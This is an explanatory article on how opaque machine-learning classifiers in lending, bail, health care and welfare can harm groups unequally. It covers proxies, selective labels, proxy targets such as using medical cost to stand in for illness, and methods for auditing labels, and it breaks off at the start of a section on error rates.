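# Unintended and unequal effects of opaque automated classification in high-stakes decisions

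## How a trained model sorts people without written criteria

Automated classification uses a computer model, called a classifier, to place people or cases in categories such as likely to repay a loan, worth interviewing, or probably fraudulent. The classifier usually computes a score for each case and places the case in the category if the score is above a threshold. Lenders were already using rating formulae in the 1940s, but in many of today's classifiers, a statistical procedure derives the rule from past cases and nobody has written it down.

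Models of this kind can harm some groups more than others without anyone intending it. For example, they may make more mistakes about women than about men, or accurately apply a policy that mostly burdens one ethnic group. Either effect is hard to notice when a model is opaque, meaning that neither the staff who use it nor the people it classifies can see the reasons for a result.

Banks use classifiers to grant credit and set interest rates, insurers use them to set premiums and select claims for investigation, and employers use them to screen applications. Hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care, welfare agencies to select benefit claims for fraud checks, and American courts to inform bail decisions. Bains's advocacy report on civil rights law, *When Machines Discriminate*, also lists apartment rentals and the surveillance of immigrants. The model's output may be the decision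 itself or a score that a staff member considers when deciding. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) considered many of the risks similar in both cases, because people tend to follow a computer's recommendation.

### Scorecards and trained models

The points scorecard is the older tool. A simple one might give a loan applicant 15 points for two to five years in the same job or 30 for more than five, add 20 for a bank account, subtract 40 for a missed payment in the past year, and approve everyone who reaches 50. Someone with three years in the job, a bank account and no missed payments scores 35 and is refused. That person can find the reason on the card, check whether the lender got the years right, see that more than five years in the job would have brought approval, and argue that the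 rule is a bad one.

Scorecards can also be built from data. Durand (1941), in *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing*, compared borrowers from samples of good and bad loans. Good loans were associated with long tenure in an occupation, having a bank account, and being a woman, the last of which surprised several credit executives. A scorecard is legible because it has only a dozen or so lines, each with its own meaning and each adding its points regardless of the others.

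Lenders that use machine learning give up written criteria to gain accuracy. A common type of model in lending, gradient-boosted trees, often combines hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no questions and assigns each applicant a number. The program fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, then adds up an applicant's numbers to get a score. A model with 500 trees and 30 end points per tree contains 15,000 numbers, plus the questions. Income may appear in 300 of the trees, raising the score in some and lowering it in others, depending on the applicant's other characteristics. Someone could trace an applicant through all 500 trees and calculate the right score without finding anything that resembles a reason for it.

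### From past loans to a refusal

Suppose a lender wants to train a model to predict whether a borrower will fail to repay. (The lender and its figures are invented.) It starts with 200,000 loans from earlier years. For each one, it has the information it held on the day of the application, such as income, occupation, postcode and recent bank transactions. These are the model's inputs, or features. Failure to repay, the real-world outcome the lender wants to predict, is the target. The lender's database has no column for that, so it uses a recorded event instead, which is whether the borrower fell ninety days behind within the first year. The answer for each old loan, written as 1 for yes or 0 for no, is the label. Real lenders make the same sort of choice. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) labelled customers of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank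 by whether they were 65 days late on a payment six months after the date of the score.

In these records, people whom the lender turned away have no label, because they never had a loan to repay. Durand faced the same problem in 1941. The samples came from lenders who had already rejected the applicants they thought undesirable, so the resulting formulae could only help to screen out more of the applicants who passed that first selection.

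Training is the step that finds the model's numbers. The program gives each past loan a score *p* between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability of default, and compares it with the label *y*. A usual measure of the error is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

which is small when score and label agree. A score of 0.9 costs about 0.1 if the borrower did default and about 2.3 if the borrower repaid. The program then changes the model in whatever way lowers the total over all the training loans, and repeats this many times. (With trees it adds another tree; with a neural network it nudges the existing numbers.) At no point does anybody tell it that income matters, or why. Any pattern that lowers the total can stay in. The lender keeps some of the old loans out of training, to check that the model also works on cases that played no part in fitting it.

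The lender turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold. If a default costs the lender four times as much as a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even at a default probability of one in five, so the lender sets the threshold at 0.20. The threshold is the only number in the finished system that a manager chose outright. An applicant who scores 0.23 is refused, and if the applicant asks why, the literal answer is that the model combined 15,000 numbers with the details on the form and got 0.23.

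Some refusals will be wrong. To see how many, imagine that the lender scored 1,000 applicants, lent to all of them anyway, and waited.

| | Borrower defaults | Borrower repays |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above 0.20 (refuse)** | 60 true positives | 100 false positives |
| **Score of 0.20 or below (lend)** | 40 false negatives | 800 true negatives |

"Positive" here means only that the model puts the case in the category it was built to detect. When that category is default, a positive counts against the applicant, and a false positive is a sound borrower who is refused a loan. In hiring the category is often "suitable", so a false negative hurts the applicant. Auditors use these four counts to calculate every error rate by which they compare groups. In ordinary business the lender never sees the whole table. The 40 false negatives show up in its accounts as losses, but the 100 false positives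 apply elsewhere, and the lender has no record that they would have repaid.

### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell attributed the opacity of such models to secrecy, lack of expertise, and the models' complexity. These problems need different remedies, and disclosure addresses only secrecy.

A model's owner may choose to keep it secret from rivals or from applicants who would game it. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that the digital bank Revolut trained on its customers' histories, reports only relative improvements in performance, on the ground that the absolute figures are "commercially sensitive". A statute or court order can end this kind of opacity by making the owner disclose the material.

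A published model may still mean nothing to a loan officer, a judge or the person refused if they lack the expertise to understand it. This complaint is old. Durand warned that the theory behind the rating formulae of 1941 was "too complex to be understandable to any but trained mathematicians", although the formulae only combined ordinary items from a loan application. Publication helps people without this training if someone who has it reads the model on their behalf.

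A model can be too complex for even a trained reader to understand. Nubank's earlier credit model, built from boosted trees, used 291 features, including hand-made summaries such as average spending over a period. Braithwaite and colleagues added a neural network with 330 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The network takes in a customer's transactions in sequence, each represented by a sign, a rough amount, a date and a text description, and derives its own features from them. They trained the combined model on 203 million rows, and the bank uses it in credit decisions for more than 100 million people. Adding the network improved a standard measure of how well the scores rank defaulters above everyone else by 1.25%, about three times the usual gain from a successful upgrade at the bank. The team could also remove 90% of the hand-made, human-readable transaction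 features that the network had made redundant, without reducing performance.

Revolut's largest model has a billion parameters. The model in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), which Ant International tested for four months on its live payment platform to detect risky payments, has about seven billion. Handing over all seven billion would satisfy a demand for disclosure but would not explain how the model decides which payments are risky. It would still let outsiders run the model on test cases and count the results, which is useful even when nobody can read the rule the model follows.

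### Proxies for group membership

Leaving ethnicity, sex and other legally protected characteristics out of a model's inputs is known as fairness through unawareness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) judges this precaution ineffective because other inputs, called proxies, carry the same information. For example, a first name on a CV can reveal gender on its own, and a browsing history can reveal it through many small signs combined.

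Several weak clues can together make it likely that a person belongs to a particular group. Suppose one in ten of the lender's applicants belongs to an ethnic minority, which puts the odds of membership at 1 to 9. If members are six times as likely as other applicants to live in a certain district, the odds for an applicant from that district rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The applicant's bank statement also shows payments to a grocer where members are eight times as likely to shop. If the two clues are independent within each group, the odds rise to 48 to 9, a probability of 84%. The lender never asked about ethnicity, but a model that uses thousands of transactions can combine many more clues like these.

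Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, applies the same rule of odds to single features and warns against judging them by averages. Sharma, who works for the American lender Upstart, gives the example of a yes-or-no variable that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. If only a few members have a "yes", the variable's average association with membership is slight. But every "yes" still marks a member, and a sufficiently flexible model can separate those people from everyone else.

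A model that can infer ethnicity from its inputs will not necessarily use it. Training favours patterns that reduce error, so the model uses proxies for ethnicity when ethnicity helped predict the label in past cases beyond what the other inputs explain. This can easily happen. For example, members of a minority with less family wealth to fall back on may default on loans more often than other people with the same income. If the lender has no data on family wealth, the model will use where applicants live and buy groceries as a substitute.

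Language models can learn such associations from data outside the lender's records. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) had five models set interest rates for loan applicants. When the prompt gave only a credit score and the applicant's university, with no mention of race, the average rates still differed by university. The experiment is poor evidence of the size of the effect in actual lending, because the prompt contained far less information than a real loan file and universities differ in more than the race of their students. It is better evidence of the mechanism, because the university's name activated the same layers of the model as an explicit statement of race.

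### Unequal results, unequal mistakes and arbitrary mistakes

People who call a classifier unfair may have different harms in mind. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of minority applicants and 14% of others, and its forecasts are equally good for both groups. The gap in refusals then reflects a real difference in wealth, which the lender may not have caused. Whether it should lend on those terms is a policy question that better prediction will not settle.

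One group can also suffer more wrongful refusals than another even when their refusal rates are equal, so comparing those rates alone would miss the difference. Suppose the lender refuses 160 of every 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. If 100 of those 160 would have defaulted in the first group but only 40 in the second, the lender has refused 60 people who would have repaid in the first group and 120 in the second.

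Other mistakes have nothing to do with a protected group. If the lender retrains its model on a different random sample of the old loans, the new version may be equally accurate overall but refuse somewhat different people, so a refusal near the threshold is partly luck. A model may also mark people down for belonging to a class no one had thought of, such as customers who top up their phones late at night. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination statutes cover only protected characteristics, so they don't help someone whom a model disadvantages through a new class unrelated to any of them, however unfair the result.

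### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law works with two theories of harm. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a bank gives women lower credit limits because they are women. Disparate impact is a disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule or model that does not mention the group. (European lawyers speak, roughly, of direct and indirect discrimination.)

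Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court barred a North Carolina power company from requiring a high school diploma or passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. The company had not shown that either requirement was related to job performance, and both excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

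Bains considers disparate impact a better fit for trained models than doctrines that require proof of intent, because few developers set out to discriminate and a claimant can hardly prove intent from a system that nobody can read. However, the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact since 2025.

Proxies make it harder to separate disparate treatment from disparate impact. Sharma counts decisions by proxy as disparate treatment, so a lender that relies on a close stand-in for race could be accused of it even if race was never an input. Credit scores also differ between demographic groups, but practitioners have come to accept that using them doesn't carry this risk. For variables that fall between credit scores and where an applicant buys groceries, lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists. Regulators have not given them a numerical threshold at which a predictor of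 repayment becomes a proxy for race.

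## Choosing what to predict and checking the labels

### Whether to predict at all

A lender, court or welfare agency considering a classifier must first decide whether a forecast about each person is a sound basis for its decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued in *Against Predictive Optimization* that people should presume that it is not a sound basis unless the developer can show how the system avoids seven common flaws. Their argument covers systems that use machine learning to forecast a person's future and then act on the forecast. They found 47 such systems in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS, which informs American bail decisions, and Upstart's lending model.

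An accurate forecast can lead to a bad decision, because the decision changes what happens next. If a judge sets high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, the bail may make reoffending more likely. The training data may also come from places unlike the one where the model is used. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for bail, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the training data, so courts there that follow its thresholds jail too many people.

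Some events are hard to predict. The health software company Epic claimed that its model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers later measured its score at 0.63. Wang and colleagues also object that the recorded target often differs from the real goal and that technical adjustments cannot fix unequal performance between groups. They argue too that a proper appeals process uses up the promised savings, and that people change their behaviour to influence their scores.

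Human decision-makers share several of these flaws. A judge setting bail is also forecasting, and nobody publishes the judge's error rate. The case for prediction therefore depends on how it compares with the people who decide now. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, working paper 2017, journal article 2018) made that comparison for bail in New York City. The paper focuses on bail because a New York judge is supposed to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court if released, not whether the defendant is guilty.

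"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" uses records of 758,027 people whom the police arrested between 2008 and 2013. It trains gradient-boosted trees to predict whether a released defendant would miss a court date, using information available to the judges, such as the current charge and the criminal record. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, which makes its headline results sound more dramatic than they are. The model gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of missing a court date. Judges released 48.5% of these defendants, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

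The judges might have known the risk and accepted it. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. If judges ranked defendants well, a stricter judge would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus the next riskiest. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all the extra defendants they jailed from the riskiest 12%, but only a third came from that group. Overall, stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Jailing in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 percentage points in the share of defendants jailed.

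A more ambitious simulation used the model's ranking to decide every case. This reduced missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by about 42% without increasing missed court dates. The ranking could also lower the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

This is good evidence for using prediction where the law already ties a decision to a forecast and a person would otherwise make that forecast less consistently. It is weaker evidence for using prediction where an organisation could act without forecasting. For example, a university could offer tutoring to all its students instead of buying software to identify likely dropouts, and a court could send every defendant a reminder. The gains are also simulated, and real judges may ignore a ranking. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień,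 2026) cites a large randomised trial in which giving judges risk scores had little effect on detention.

### Outcomes known only for some people

Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision determined whose outcomes can be seen. Rejected loan applicants and uninvestigated welfare claimants raise the same problem. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* could estimate the risk that someone was carrying a weapon only from police stops in which officers frisked the person.

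Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes for jailed defendants using those of released defendants with similar records. This works if the judges saw nothing important beyond the record. Suppose two men have the same charge and history, but only one has an employer vouch for him at the hearing. The judge releases that man and jails the other. If the released man then appears in court, copying his outcome to the jailed man makes the jailed man look safer than he was. Kleinberg and colleagues found broadly similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information. They also trained a model to imitate the judges, and releasing defendants in the order it ranked them worked better than the judges' actual decisions. What the judges saw beyond the file seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

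Without such an assumption, the data give only a range. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of them miss a hearing. If the court had released everyone, the rate of missed hearings could be anywhere from 10.5%, if all 300 jailed defendants would have appeared, to 40.5%, if none would have. The share of reliable defendants whom the court jailed could likewise be anywhere from zero to 34% (300 of 895). *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) shows that comparisons of judges' error rates by race depend on the same unknown. Data from lenient judges can narrow the range. If one judge releases 900 of 1,000 similar defendants and 150 miss a hearing, the rate with everyone released must be between 15% and 25%.

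*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines the harder case, in which the judge saw information missing from the data. There, too, the evidence gives only a range. To get a single figure, an analyst has to assume that release was random among people with the same record.

The assumption can matter more than the choice of model. Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model on bail cases from Pennsylvania, from a set of 90,732, and treated the jailed defendants in five different ways:

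- keeping the recorded label, which is nearly always "appeared", because a defendant in custody can hardly miss a hearing;
- assuming that all of them would have failed to appear;
- leaving them out;
- leaving them out, but giving more weight to released defendants who resembled them;
- giving each one an outcome based on the most similar released defendants.

Changing how the jailed defendants were handled moved the predictions more than changing the type of model. The extra weighting made almost no difference compared with leaving those defendants out. All the models predicted poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.1 between prediction and outcome on cases where the outcome was known. No data can show which way of handling the jailed defendants is right, but the two extreme assumptions provide a useful test. If a defendant's score changes a lot between them, it depends mainly on a guess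 about people whose outcomes nobody observed.

Selective labels also distort tests of a finished model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparities only among accepted people. It considers filling in the missing labels with a second model, but this again relies on assumptions.

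A lender can get better evidence by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise refuse. The hypothetical lender in the previous section refused 160 of every 1,000 applicants, of whom 60 would have defaulted, and each default cost it four times what a repaid loan earned. Lending to a random tenth of the 160 would result in about six defaults and ten repaid loans, for a net loss equal to the profit on 14 repaid loans. The lender's net profit on the applicants it accepts equals the profit on 640 repaid loans, so the experiment would cost it about 2% of that.

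The worst way to handle a missing outcome is to treat it as a negative one. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020), which used Dutch welfare data, labeled everyone without a recorded repayment claim as "lawful". Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claimants break the rules in each of two districts. The agency investigates half the claimants in one district and a tenth in the other, and its findings are always correct. For every 1,000 claimants, it finds about 50 violations in the first district and ten in the second. If everyone else is labeled lawful, a model trained on these labels will predict that claimants in the first district are five times as likely to break the rules.

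### Cost as a substitute for illness

Even when every person has an outcome, it may not be the thing the organisation cares about. Wang and colleagues compared goals and targets for their eight systems, including these four:

| System | Goal | Target in the data |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (bail) | Pretrial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child welfare) | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals within two years |
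| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as high-risk |
| ImpactPro (health care) | Medical risk | Health care costs |

All four targets depend partly on what other people did. For example, children enter foster care when an agency decides to remove them, so a model that predicts placement also predicts how the agency tends to decide.

The health care model is the best-documented case. Health systems use it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the model's inputs, scores and target from a large academic hospital, along with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White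 patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

The model uses insurance claims from one year to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next. Race is not an input. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs the following year. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who only checked the predictions against the label, actual costs, would have found little wrong.

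Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores, which forecast healthcare costs, against patients' illnesses. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These gaps arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to take time off work. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. Because less money is spent on their care, an accurate forecast of costs will tend to rank Black patients below White patients who are equally ill.

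The study's most famous result is that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. To do this, they used each patient's race and the illnesses recorded in the year covered by the model's predictions. No model could have those illness records in advance, so 46.5% is better understood as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what a repair would achieve. Accounts of the study often credit the increase to a better label, although the simulation did not involve a new one. For example, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that replacing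 cost with a closer measure of need would have had this effect.

The actual experiment with labels had a smaller effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, except that each predicted a different outcome, and looked at the patients above the 97th percentile:

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs in the group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the group |
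|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, with a modest loss of accuracy in predicting costs. The manufacturer repeated the analysis in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A trial version of the model that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

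Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The new label also has weaknesses. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses than illnesses, so if Black patients get less care, a count of diagnosed conditions still understates their need. The programme also assumes that the sickest patients will benefit most, but none of these labels measures benefit. Ragnedda and Ruiu make a stronger case when they ask auditors to record who chose the target, what alternatives they considered, and why they thought each proxy represented the goal. At the hospital, someone would then have had to justify choosing cost.

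### Labels made by caseworkers

In Rotterdam, the labels came from the city's investigators. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model developed with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and most of its training data, and published an analysis in 2023.

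Everyone in the training data had been investigated and labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, so the model predicted whether an investigator would find something irregular. The city had chosen some of these people at random and others because of anonymous tips or as part of themed investigations, which might cover, say, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data were labelled "yes fraud", compared with 21% in a random sample.

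The training data inflated the model's scores because the odds of a violation were 1 to 1 in the data but 21 to 79 among all recipients. If that had been the only difference, multiplying each person's odds by 0.27 would have corrected the scores, and a score of 0.7 would have meant a risk of about 38%. But the training data also differed in ways that no single factor can correct. They included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless by far the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

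Rotterdam's model also used caseworkers' opinions as inputs, including comments on recipients' appearance and how well they coped with pressure. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) points out that nobody can tell how much such a model reflects who commits fraud and how much it reflects whom the city used to suspect. The paper sees the model's indicators about motherhood, relationships and language as a continuation of older Dutch ideas about who deserves welfare. That history makes biased labels plausible, but nobody has shown that Rotterdam's caseworkers discriminated. Lighthouse Reports never received the labels, so it could not compare error rates between groups.

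Amsterdam's later welfare model was also trained on subjective labels. When a hiring vendor trains a model on a firm's current employees, the model learns whom the firm's managers liked in the past. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) suggests that parents and caseworkers who fill in risk assessments may choose scores that suit their own aims.

### How unequal mistakes enter the labels

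A small difference in how staff treat innocent people can create a large difference in the labels. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 welfare claimants, 100 of whom broke the rules. Investigators catch all 100 in each group, but they also wrongly mark 2% of the innocent people in group A and 6% in group B as rule-breakers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
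| Innocent people wrongly marked | 18 | 54 |
| Positive labels | 118 | 154 |
| Rate according to the labels | 11.8% | 15.4% |
| Share of positive labels that are wrong | 15% | 35% |

The true violation rate is 10% in both groups, but in the labels violations appear nearly a third more common in group B. A model with access to proxies for group membership will learn to score group B higher. If it reproduces the labels perfectly, a test against those labels will show no errors, even though the model flags 72 innocent people.

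A model that flagged exactly the 100 real cases in each group would look worse, because an auditor who trusted the labels would conclude that it had missed 18 cases in group A and 54 in group B. The apparent remedy would be to flag more people in group B. The labels therefore need checking before anyone uses them to compare error rates.

If the agency knows how often its staff make mistakes, it can recover the true rate. Let *r* be the rate according to the labels, *s* the share of true cases that staff catch, and *f* the share of innocent people they wrongly mark. The true rate is

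(*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For group B this is (0.154 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06), or 10%. The labels contain no information about *f*, so the agency can find it only by re-examining a sample of cases.

### Checking the labels

The agency should begin with a written definition that someone outside the office could apply. "Fraud" is too vague. "Received more than €500 to which the claimant was not entitled, and had been told to report the income" is better because it separates the facts from the judgement. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns against using factual labels to train a model that will judge people, because people label differently when they record a fact than when they decide whether a rule was broken. An agency that wants both kinds of label should ask for them separately. The definition should also explain how to handle borderline cases and missing evidence.

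It should then draw the sample at random from everyone the model will score, including people it never investigated. Reviewing only past positives would reveal false accusations but no missed cases. The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference between groups from chance. Suppose reviewers look at 100 innocent people from each group and find that staff wrongly marked 2% of one and 6% of the other. The four-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so it could be chance. With 500 people from each group, the margin falls to about 2.5 points.

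Two people should label each case without consulting each other. Raw agreement between them can mislead, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, corrects for this. Suppose two reviewers label 200 files:

| | Reviewer 2: violation | Reviewer 2: none |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1: violation** | 30 | 20 |
| **Reviewer 1: none** | 10 | 140 |

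They agree on 170 files, or 85%. Reviewer 1 finds a violation in 25% of files and Reviewer 2 in 20%. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 65% of files. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

(0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. At 0.57, the outcome often depends on who reviews the file. The agency should also calculate kappa for each group, since reviewers may apply a definition consistently to employees with payslips but not to people with irregular earnings.

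Both reviewers may agree on a wrong label because they share a prejudice. Blind relabelling can expose this. The agency removes names, birthplaces, photographs and the original label from the files, has reviewers label them again, and compares the new labels with the old. For a cleaner test, it can randomly assign reviewers to see either the full file or the redacted one. If reviewers mark 6% of innocent people in group B when they see the names and 2% when they do not, the names are the likely cause. But a redacted file may still contain proxies, such as the name of a school. It also contains only what the first investigator chose to write down, so for some cases the agency has to gather the evidence again.

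Reviewers should give their own answer before they see the model's, or they may anchor on it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) had people and language models label the same texts, and revealed the model's output only after the people had made their first judgement. An expert then settled the disagreements. In several cases the model was right and the people had overlooked something, so seeing its answer afterwards can be useful.

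The agency should keep a record of every dispute, with both labels, the ruling, the reason for it, and the version of the definition in force. If many disputes concern the same clause, it probably needs rewriting. The record should also include successful appeals. Otherwise, a claimant whom a court has cleared may still be labeled "yes fraud" in next year's training data.

Even carefully made reference data can contain many errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) rechecked parts of two datasets that researchers use to test how well language models translate sentences into formal logic. About 42% of the items in each had errors, and correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points. Judging a welfare claim is a different task, so the error rate may not carry over, but the result shows how far bad labels can distort a test of a good model. The project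 also used language models to direct human reviewers to the items most likely to be wrong. This lets reviewers find errors while checking fewer items, but those items are not a random sample, so they cannot be used on their own to estimate how common errors are.

### Categories that no human defined

Some categories have no definition to check. A clustering program groups people with similar records without using labels, and a trained model may divide customers into risk segments of its own. Someone usually gives the groups names afterwards, such as "disengaged claimants", which can make them seem better defined than they are.

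An organisation can test whether a cluster is stable by rerunning the program on a new random sample of the data, with a different starting point, and comparing where it puts the people who appear in both samples. Suppose 100 of these people were in the original cluster, 90 are in the most similar cluster from the second run, and 60 are in both. The overlap is 60 of the 130 people in either cluster, or 46%. The other 40 people from the original cluster were grouped differently only because the sample and starting point changed. If the overlap stays this low over many runs, the cluster is too unstable to justify a decision about anyone.

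A stable cluster may still not mean what its name suggests. To test the name, the organisation can give some staff files from inside and outside the cluster, labelled as such, and ask them to describe the difference in writing. Other staff then use the description to sort new files. If they do little better than chance, the description is wrong or the cluster has no meaning that people can use. If they succeed, the organisation has a definition that it can publish and a claimant can dispute. The test matters because official categories tend to acquire authority. According to research on Peru's household-targeting system described in LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, the way a government classifies poverty can reshape its idea of who deserves support.

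The remaining check is to count how many members of each protected group fall into each category. This is necessary even when the inputs look harmless, as they did in the formula the Dutch student grants agency used to select students for fraud checks. The formula added up points for age and for the distance between the student's address and the parents' home, then multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education. The factor was 1.2 at the lowest vocational levels and 1.0 in higher professional education, so a student with 70 points would score 84 ("very high risk") at the lowest vocational levels but 70 ("high risk") in higher professional education.

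*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used clustering to look for groups that the formula treated differently. The clusters tracked migration background through proxies, even though the formula does not include ethnicity. Van Schie and colleagues report that among 397 accused students represented by one group of lawyers, 97% had a migration background. People who hire a lawyer are a selected group, so the percentage may not hold for all accused students, but it is high enough to justify a proper count.

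### Correcting labels from language models

Organisations can also have a language model label free text, such as case notes. The written instruction gives the category a rough definition, but nobody can be sure how the model applies it. Better models reduce only some labelling mistakes. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separated mistakes specific to a model from mistakes caused by an ambiguous task. GPT-5 made fewer model-specific mistakes than the much older GPT-3.5. The rate of mistakes due to ambiguity differed by less than one percentage point between the two models on each of four tasks, and better prompts hardly helped. If an agency defines "uncooperative" vaguely, a newer model is therefore unlikely to correct the resulting mistakes.

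Small labelling errors can also produce false findings in later analysis. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that when no relationship existed, researchers using uncorrected labels from language models would still find one 30% to 38% of the time, rather than the 5% expected with a conventional test. A statistical correction using as few as 100 human labels fixed this, but simply mixing in some human labels did not.

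A hand-labeled random sample can be used to correct a rate estimated by a language model. Suppose a model reads 10,000 case notes and marks 17.5% of them as mentioning addiction. Staff label 500 randomly chosen notes without seeing the model's answers and find addiction mentioned in 60, while the model marked 90 of the same notes. The model overstates the rate by 30 out of 500, or six percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 11.5%. More elaborate versions, known as prediction-powered inference, can also correct the results of a regression. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for this in Python and R.

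Once people have labeled a sample, the model's labels may add little. Suppose the 30-note difference arose because the model wrongly marked 36 notes and missed six. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, while the 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 12% with a margin of 2.8 points. *Large Language Model Hacking* found that with 1,000 human labels, using them alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones.

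A single correction for all claimants can hide unequal errors. If the model overstates addiction by two percentage points in one group and by ten in another, subtracting the average of six will be wrong for both, so the human sample has to be large enough to correct each group separately. The correction gives the agency a good estimate of how many notes mention addiction, but it doesn't change any individual's label. Unless someone checks the labels against the notes, a classifier trained on them will learn the model's mistakes, and staff who rely on them will act on those mistakes.

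## Counting who is misclassified

Once an organisation has labels it trusts, it can count its classifier's mistakes. In this procedure, called error analysis, an analyst sorts the labelled cases into the four counts from the lender's table: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The analyst does this for each group of people and turns the counts into rates, because a large group will have more mistakes than a small one even if the classifier's error rate is the same for both.

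People can look at the same four counts and disagree about whether a classifier is any good, because they divide by different totals. For a welfare agency that flags claims for investigation, these are the main rates:

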